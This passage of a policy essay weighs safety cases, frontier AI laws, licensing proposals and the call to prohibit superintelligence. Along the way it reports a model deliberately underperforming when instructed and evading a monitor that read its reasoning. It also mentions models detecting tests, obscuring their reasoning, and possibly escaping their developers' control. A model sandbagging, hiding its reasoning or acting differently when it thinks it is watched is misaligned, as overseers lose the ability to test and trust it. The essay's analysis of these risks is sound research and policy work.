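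Some doubts concern the warning levels, which OpenAI called difficult to set and, for three of the tests, based partly on a survey of 14 experts. Others concern the tests, which use harmless substitutes for dangerous work. SecureBio also found that Astra was the first model it had tested to design plausible proteins within the limits of SecureBio's own task, which counts against the claim. An expert might also get the missing predictions from specialised software and use Astra for the rest.

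Astra might also have underperformed on purpose. When OpenAI told it to do so on a different test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning flagged less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Nothing suggests that Astra did this in the biology tests, but an inability argument is sound only if there is some reason to believe that the model was trying.

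### How confident can a safety case be?

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify such doubts using an existing template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The template's main claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two supporting claims are that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. If either supporting claim fails, so does the main claim.

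They examined a fragment with seven components, all of which had to be right. If the components are independent and we have confidence c in each, our confidence in the whole is c⁷. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, we need

c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

or 99.3% confidence in each component. Their second method adds up the doubts instead, so seven doubts of about 0.7% use up the permitted 5%, which gives the same answer. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. A full safety case is much longer. If it had 70 such components, each would need about 99.93%.

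Confidence in the argument is separate from the risk stated in the claim, as in Ord and colleagues' work on colliders. A developer could make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 1%, and hold it with more confidence. It could also support one claim with several independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did for black holes. Barrett and colleagues accept that this might improve the result but doubt that developers can reach 99.3% confidence on questions about future events, such as what attackers will do with a model.

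Someone also has to supply the number for each component. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate probabilities, partly because other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. This is useful, but models with similar training may make the same mistake. The paper also recommends that outsiders search for flaws, which seems more valuable because a developer will have trouble noticing what it has overlooked.

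### Paper safety

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers in such industries start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly write theirs after the model is built, to justify releasing it. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in tests, when its safety should come from engineering decisions made throughout development.

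They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it supports the claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument. A low test score does not by itself show that a model is harmless. Someone has to argue that the test covers the relevant skills and that a real attacker could not get more out of the model than the testers did. Without that argument, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only approves a decision already made.

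The criticism fits Astra in one respect. Feakins and colleagues give models with more obscure reasoning as an example of a hazard that managers should consider before development. Late in training, Astra became much better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. OpenAI measured the change but was still investigating the cause when it released the model. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because engineers can often trace an engine's behaviour to a design decision, while AI developers often discover what a model does only by testing it. AI developers can start a safety case earlier, but they will still depend heavily on tests at the end.

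### Promises to stop

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues, which would meet part of this criticism. Anthropic had already moved in the other direction. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised regular reports on the risks of its models and published plans for improving its safeguards.

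Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe, because less careful competitors would set the pace and the company that paused would lose influence and the chance to study the newest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while rivals pressed ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the policy, welcomed its emphasis on openness but worried that, without firm limits, danger could grow gradually without anyone raising an alarm.

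The argument about competitors is reasonable, but under the new rule Anthropic's decision to pause depends on how far behind its rivals are, as well as on its own model and safeguards. In a close race, the company could keep training a model that it would have paused under the old rule. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

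OpenAI's pause in August showed that a company can sometimes stop alone. Axios reported that the pause came days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough and that it did not need to slow down. But OpenAI's main pause lasted two weeks, and it released Astra soon afterwards. The pause does not show whether a company would accept a year's delay while its rivals continued, and Anthropic has in effect said that it would not.

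A requirement that applied to every developer would remove most of Anthropic's objection, because no company would fall behind by obeying it. It would also be harder to satisfy than a requirement for a safety case before release, because the developer would have to argue, before continuing training, about abilities the model does not yet have. Barrett and colleagues thought high confidence would be hardest to reach in predictions of this kind.

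## Laws and bills on releasing frontier AI

The European Union and California already have laws that apply to every large developer of frontier AI, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. All four require companies to assess or disclose the dangers of their models, but none requires them to show a regulator that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it.

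### Disclosing, assessing and blocking

A duty to disclose gives outsiders information but leaves the company free to release the model. A duty to assess requires the company to look for dangers, but often sets no limit on how much danger is acceptable. A power to block lets an official or a judge stop the release, so the law has to specify which side must persuade them.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the broadest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these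 duties with fines. It can also demand access to a model, evaluate it and, where necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report on it by the time of release. The code comes closer than any of the state laws to requiring a demonstration of safety, but each company sets its own risk limits and judges whether it has met them.

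The AI Act requires evidence before sale for AI systems that do certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, though these rules have yet to take effect. Each system must be checked against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and for most of these uses the provider does the check itself.

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 impose similar duties, which The Paypers compares with California's.

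| Law | Disclose | Assess | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and technical documents to officials | Test the model, then assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California, SB 53 | Framework and model reports to the public; critical incidents to the state within 15 days | Assess catastrophic risks under the company's own framework | None |
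| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | Similar to California, with a new state office to oversee companies | None; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar, plus independent audits of compliance | None |

The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The audits in Illinois add an outside check on whether a company followed its safety framework, but they don't show that the framework is strict enough.

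*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions, but it requires them to disclose the supporting evidence and gives government bodies a way to check it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules, which makes SB 53 mainly a way to gather the evidence needed to set a later threshold.

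California may soon want such a threshold. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Another recommendation would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

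### Three proposals for stopping a release

Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term danger that it would kill or badly injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Only dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's escape from its developer's control would count. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

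California's law uses the same loss figures to define the risks that a company must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to define what the government must prove before it can stop a release.

The US government has already acted against a developer without such a procedure. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Involving a judge would give companies some protection against officials who act hastily or for political reasons. Anthropic has a particular interest in that protection because the Trump administration had also banned it from the Pentagon in February.

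Under the draft, independent evaluators would review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main objections. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they evaluate could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Suppose each of five evaluators independently has an even chance of finding an imminent risk in a model. The chance that at least one would clear the model is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and a company that could guess their views in advance could hire that one.

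Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable", but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. That change wouldn't by itself make a dangerous model easier to stop.

In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for AI based on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* quotes the main passage of the proposal. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests were "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

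The most demanding of the three proposals comes from a committee of British MPs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute tests models only when companies cooperate, and it has no regulatory powers. The committee listed ten gaps in the British system, including missing definitions of acceptable risk, the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release" and weak safeguards for irreversible releases.

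The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Ministers would use technical evidence from the institute to decide which risks society should accept. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

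In evidence to the committee, developers promised not to release unsafe models, but each company used different safety thresholds and judged its own compliance. The committee gave the choice of limits to ministers because they answer to Parliament. The European Commission had likewise called the acceptable level of risk a political matter in 2000. Scientists can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but they can't determine from that estimate whether the public should bear the risk in return for the model's benefits.

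On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists independent checks on developers among his aims. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. This keeps the voluntary arrangement that the committee wants to replace.

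### One ambiguous model

In a hypothetical case, novices who used a model planned a biological attack somewhat better than novices who had only the internet, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. The model behaved well in alignment tests, although it often identified them as possible tests. From all the evidence, the evaluators estimated a 20% chance that the model would give real help to someone trying to kill more than 50 people.

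Under Anthropic's draft, the company could release this model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to stop it. If the department had to show that the model would more likely than not give real help, the standard in most American civil cases, a 20% chance would be far too low. A judge might instead decide that a 20% chance of such a disaster is itself a foreseeable risk. The loss thresholds don't resolve this, because they set how large the harm must be, not how likely. The department would also have to show that the danger was imminent, which would be difficult if nobody was known to be planning an attack, so the model would probably go on sale.

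Under Hassabis's proposal, the standards body would have at most 30 days to examine the model. That is ten times as long as Apollo Research had with Astra, but probably too short to study what novices can do in a real laboratory. While the scheme was voluntary, the company could release the model whatever the result. Once passing became compulsory, the model would pass if the body required 75% confidence that it would not give real help, but fail if the body required 95%.

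Under the British committee's proposal, the developer would have to substantiate its claim that the model was safe, and this evidence would not support a strong claim. The regulator could delay the release. The developer might then run a larger trial, or add safeguards and argue that the model posed an acceptable risk with them, even if it did not without them. If the developer added safeguards, the delay would have made the model safer as well as producing evidence about it.

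| Question | Anthropic's draft bill | Hassabis's standards body | Commons committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must persuade whom? | The Commerce Department must persuade a judge | The developer must satisfy the body, once review is compulsory | The developer must satisfy a regulator |
| Of what? | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the stated losses | That the model passes the agreed tests | That the safety claims hold and the risk is within limits set by ministers |
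| What happens to the ambiguous model? | Probably released | Released at first; later it depends on the pass mark | Probably delayed |
| What if a danger appears later? | The department asks the judge to halt the model | The developer and the body work on the flaw | The regulator can restrict or suspend the service |

Suppose developers built ten models with results like these. If the 20% estimate is right, releasing all ten would mean wrongly approving about two that give attackers real help, and holding back all ten would mean wrongly refusing about eight that don't. The two wrong approvals could still be much worse than the eight wrong refusals if each could contribute to a massacre. The harm from a wrong refusal depends on how long the delay lasts and how useful the model would have been.

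Delay is easier to justify if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and train it to ignore its safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy. The 20% estimate would then have to hold without safeguards and for as long as people kept using the copies. Britain could do little about this alone, because most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside its jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. People in Britain could also download weights published abroad.

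### Licensing AI as medicines are licensed

Several proposals would go further and require a licence for each new frontier model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants assessment, auditing and licensing before release, and would require developers to prove that their systems are suitable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, recommended tests modelled on the FDA's in his 2023 Senate testimony. A separate British committee, on human rights, has proposed a public body that could test new systems before sale and withdraw dangerous ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*.

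The institutional parts of drug licensing carry over fairly well. A law can put the burden of proof on the developer, give officials the full test results, and require staged release and monitoring after release. OpenAI voluntarily restricted Astra's hacking ability to vetted defenders. A licence could make such a stage compulsory and make wider access depend on evidence from it. These measures have some support among specialists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts about 27 ways to reduce risk. Outside audits and risk assessments before release were among the three that stood out, and over 60% of the experts agreed that they were effective in each of four areas of risk.

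Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies would pay their evaluators and could look for lenient ones. Drug licensing also deals with this problem. Drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, but they can't seek US approval from a more lenient agency.

The statistics of drug trials apply only partly to AI models. A drug company can't enrol a million patients before approval, but testers can ask a model a million questions in a short time. If it never misbehaves, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million similar questions. This is useful evidence about accidents in ordinary use, but not about attackers, who search for wording that defeats the safeguards rather than choosing questions at random. They can share that wording, so a failure that testers would meet once in a million questions could then happen whenever someone uses it.

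A model, unlike a drug, may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A comment published under Marcus's article compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which could detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Developers could train models to pass the standards body's tests if it published them in advance. But if the body kept its tests secret and changed them often, a company that failed would find it hard to tell whether the body had treated it fairly.

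Four other features of drug licensing fit AI poorly:

- The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases, so a trial can measure whether it works. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and a regulator could not easily weigh its risk against a single measured benefit.
- A drug mainly affects the person who takes it, who can accept the risk. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker.
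- A drug stays the same after approval, whereas companies change their models often.
- The FDA normally aims to finish a standard review about ten months after accepting an application. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra, so a review that long would outlast the period in which the model was new.

Updates are the easiest of these problems to reduce. The Commons committee would require a new assessment only after a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. An AI licence could likewise allow a developer to correct factual errors freely but require new tests before it gave the model access to more tools. Some small changes could still have large and unexpected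 effects.

Licensing a dangerous capability or use therefore seems more workable than licensing a whole model. A regulator could ask whether a model gives novices real help with biological weapons and which safeguards reduce that help, as companies already do in their own policies. The regulator could not run a trial that established the model's effect on everything people might do with it.

### How much evidence justifies regulation

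One objection to all these proposals is that regulation itself needs evidence to justify it. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer made the best-known case for "permissionless innovation" in a book of that name. He argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, most problems can be dealt with when they appear, because society adapts and because rules written in advance prevent benefits that nobody foresaw. He allowed precaution for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Anthropic's draft similarly requires a large and imminent danger before the government can act.

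By this standard, the record so far gives little reason to block a model. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents leading companies recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the record would look the same shortly before a first disaster. The record also depends on what companies choose or are forced to disclose.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring too much evidence before regulating AI leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies control access to their models and can disclose results selectively. Researchers also find familiar, easily measured harms before unprecedented or diffuse ones. The paper cites tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.

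One proposed remedy is to begin with rules that produce evidence. A duty to register models, report incidents or admit outside researchers restricts a company much less than a ban, so it should need less justification. Randall reached a similar conclusion about the precautionary principle in general. This argument strongly supports laws like SB 53. It gives less support to blocking a particular model, because a ban restricts companies more and may prevent the use that would have produced more evidence.

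The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which shaped SB 53, counts as evidence both observed harms and predictions based on technical methods, modelling and historical experience. This lets policymakers act before people are harmed, but modelled harms are easier to dispute than observed ones, and a court asked to halt a product might give them little weight.

In a 2025 paper, the economist Kim Kaivanto tried to reconcile the precautionary and innovation principles. The principles conflict in their strong forms, but Kaivanto argues that their weak forms both require regulators to consider the losses from wrongly blocking a technology as well as those from wrongly allowing it. Under this approach, regulators should block a technology if the expected loss from wrongly allowing it is much greater than from wrongly blocking it, and allow it if that loss is much smaller. In intermediate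 cases, they should allow limited use and monitor the results.

The ambiguous model shows how this works. Let H be the harm if the model is dangerous and we release it, and B the benefit we lose if it is harmless and we refuse it. With a 20% chance of danger, release has an expected cost of 0.2H and refusal has an expected cost of 0.8B. Suppose that a limited trial would cause a tenth of the harm and lose half of the benefit. Its expected cost is

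0.1 × 0.2H + 0.5 × 0.8B = 0.02H + 0.4B

Full release is best if H is less than about 2.2 times B, refusal is best if H is more than 20 times B, and the trial is best in between. These thresholds depend on how well the trial contains the harm. If the trial gave people the weights, it might cause 90% of the harm of full release. Its expected loss would then be 0.18H + 0.4B, and either release or refusal would be at least as good for any values of H and B. The trial is therefore a useful compromise for a model that a company can monitor and switch off, but not for one that people can copy.

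Kaivanto shows that the two weak principles are compatible, but people can accept both and still disagree about every estimate of benefit and harm. A company may expect enormous benefits from early release, while a biologist may think that one engineered epidemic would outweigh them all.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the same problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The report doesn't recommend particular laws, but it warns that tests before release often fail to predict how a system will behave in use, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

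The previous year's edition identified two ways to ease the dilemma. Some policies require stronger safeguards when evidence of a danger appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The first kind fails if tests miss the danger, and the second fails the same way unless regulators refuse to accept a clean result from a weak test as evidence of safety. For a model like Astra, which often considered that it might be in a test, regulators would have to decide how strongly its good behaviour indicated that it was safe.

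## The call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown safe

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. It would apply earlier than most laws and bills on frontier AI, which deal with models that companies have already trained.

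*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names some of the first signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

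The signatories had different reasons for signing. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, described some of these reasons in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from November 2025. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, saw losing control of AI as a threat to national security. Others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and some faith leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. Evidence that engineers could control a superintelligence might satisfy Mullen but not the others.

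### The poll

The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description that respondents read first. It defined "Superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, with examples such as inventing new technologies and improving their own abilities. It mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents also read that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some of them.

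The pollsters classified 64% of respondents as "not bought in". This group consists of the 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and the roughly 34% who would allow it only after someone confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% wanted development left to normal business processes or done as quickly as possible.

Hardin's press release describes all 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is more accurate, because it mentions those who answered "never". Only about a third of respondents took roughly the statement's position, and nearly as many took a stricter one. Tegmark claims that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible",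 including people who would leave the matter to business.

When the pollsters asked about each policy separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% supported pausing it immediately until it was proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, although a government could not do both at once. The poll is good evidence that Americans want caution, but weaker evidence that they want this particular threshold.

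### What the statement leaves open

| Setting | What the statement specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | Its introduction mentions human obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction | Whether "safely" covers all of these |
| Who must prove | Development is prohibited by default, so the burden falls on those who want to build | Who would judge the evidence |
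| How firmly | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Who counts as a scientist, what share is broad, and which public must agree |
| About what | That development will be safe and controllable | How small the remaining risk must be |
| What stays off limits | Development as well as release | When ordinary AI research becomes development of superintelligence |

Like the 2010 decision on geoengineering, the statement does not appoint anyone to decide when the evidence is good enough. Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate. He wanted to show that most people favour some restriction, so that politicians would have a reason to work out the details.

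The definitions of "safe" and "broad" could determine whether the condition is met. A 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, found that 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% gave a lower chance. If "safe" meant a risk below 10%, the condition would have been met in 2023, two years before it was proposed, with "broad" set at 60% of researchers but not at 90%. Few supporters of the statement would accept a 10% risk of extinction, so a vote on safety needs to specify a level of risk.

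The result also depends on who gets a vote. In the debate, Tegmark wanted companies to persuade independent experts with no money at stake. This would exclude most of the people who know the newest models best, because they work for the companies and would profit from a favourable answer. Scientists can also disagree about whether a consensus exists, as they have over GM crops. American drug law avoids this problem by requiring evidence from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that a drug works, even if some experts disagree.

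The wording also requires consensus that development "will" be safe, which is a prediction about the developers as well as a technical claim. A researcher might believe that a careful team could control a superintelligence but expect a careless team to build it first. That researcher could not join the consensus, and a better control method alone would not change that.

The signatories disagree about what evidence would be enough. Bengio wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to an absolute standard. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be beyond our understanding and control. If so, no evidence could meet the condition. Public support, the other condition, could not rise above 70% if the 30% of Americans who answered "never" kept to that answer. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*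 argues that the statement is in effect a permanent ban because neither condition can be cleanly met. That is too strong, since a government could define both conditions so that surveys could show they were met, but it fairly describes how some signatories understand them.

### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to the statement because of its conditions. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if it had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was troubled by the idea of waiting "until proven safe", his phrase for the scientific condition, because he could not see how existing research could continue under it.

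In the debate with Tegmark, Ball argued that researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do this, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel run by governments. Ball thought such a cartel could be dangerous in itself, and he doubted that countries would cooperate enough to put a ban into effect.

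Ball also expected trouble with the definition of superintelligence. He imagined a model that solves the great open problems in mathematics, reasons about law better than any lawyer and speeds up AI research, yet poses none of the dangers Tegmark fears. He thought such a model would probably exist by about 2030, and that a law against superintelligence might ban it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collected several replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended vague statements of values because they let people discover that others share their concern and then work out specific plans. He also asked why the enforcement Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised that Ball would have preferred "never". He assumed the conditions were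 a compromise meant to appeal to people like Ball.

Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. In the debate, Tegmark argued that a law need not define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that a system would not cause them.

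This answers the problem of definition, but it describes a licence rather than the prohibition that the statement calls for. A panel could grant a licence without a broad consensus or a public vote. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He argues that people should instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most technologies, because not building it also has serious downsides. The risk would have to be far lower than it is now, but not zero. Ball had made a related point that aircraft makers don't have to prove a plane will never crash. Requiring acceptable risk instead of proof therefore removes part of Ball's objection, but researchers would still need a way to measure the risk without building the system.

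Tests on weaker models would help only if stronger ones failed in similar ways. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Like Ball, they therefore doubt that researchers can settle the question in advance with today's models, but they conclude that nobody should take the next step yet. Physicists assessing colliders could examine stars that cosmic rays had struck for billions of years, but there is no comparable natural record for superintelligence.

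The more reasonable conclusion depends mostly on how likely disaster is. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark thought the chance of losing control was over 90% if companies could release superintelligence without having to meet safety standards. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a critique of Ball, attributes his optimism to the view that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and argues that it would only need to be better than us.

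### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the danger of extinction from AI. Their draft treaty shows what enforcing a prohibition might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model. The coalition would prohibit training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would require approval and monitoring for training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not below that.

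These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the EU presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵. People could keep using existing models, but new training at that scale would stop. Mowshowitz, however, thought a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for the next few years, so two readings of the same short statement lead to very different policies. MIRI's researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Article I of the full draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the same reason for banning activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, and the draft calls its numbers best guesses.

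To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and allow large groups of them only in monitored facilities. An unmonitored group could have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, they would take about four years to reach the prohibited level but only about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval.

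Limits on computing would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² after

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

and developers could then train it without approval. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. There would be exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

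The draft confirms part of Ball's prediction, because it needs a powerful enforcer that can control chips, restrict scientists and sanction countries that refuse to cooperate. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. That justifies accepting some risk of tyranny only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and give its owners enough power to make the alternative worse.

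Delay would also make the agreement harder to enforce. The draft mainly controls training, on the assumption that existing models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. If one were, governments would also have to control who could run it. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, so a treaty signed now might need these more intrusive controls.

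### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades. They think a pause of five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI alignment;
- there is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
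- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious development project is ready to proceed under global monitoring.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The draft sets exact limits for starting the halt but none for ending it. It doesn't specify how many years of success are needed or which problems count. Researchers could presumably build a record on existing models, but it would not cover problems that appear only in more capable ones. The monitored project would supply the missing evidence, and it looks much like the authorised monopoly that Ball feared.

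The halt could also end before any of these conditions are met. If leaders suspected a rival of secretly breaking the agreement, they might decide it was safer to abandon it and be the first to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments were not ready to sign such a treaty in 2025. Since then, calls for restraint have grown. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer warned that "superintelligence is arriving", and that a member of Congress responded by calling for a ban. According to 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*, Anthropic has put off training its next model for at least six weeks, and OpenAI has proposed common industry standards. Both steps are much smaller than a halt of unknown length.

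### Consensus or a number

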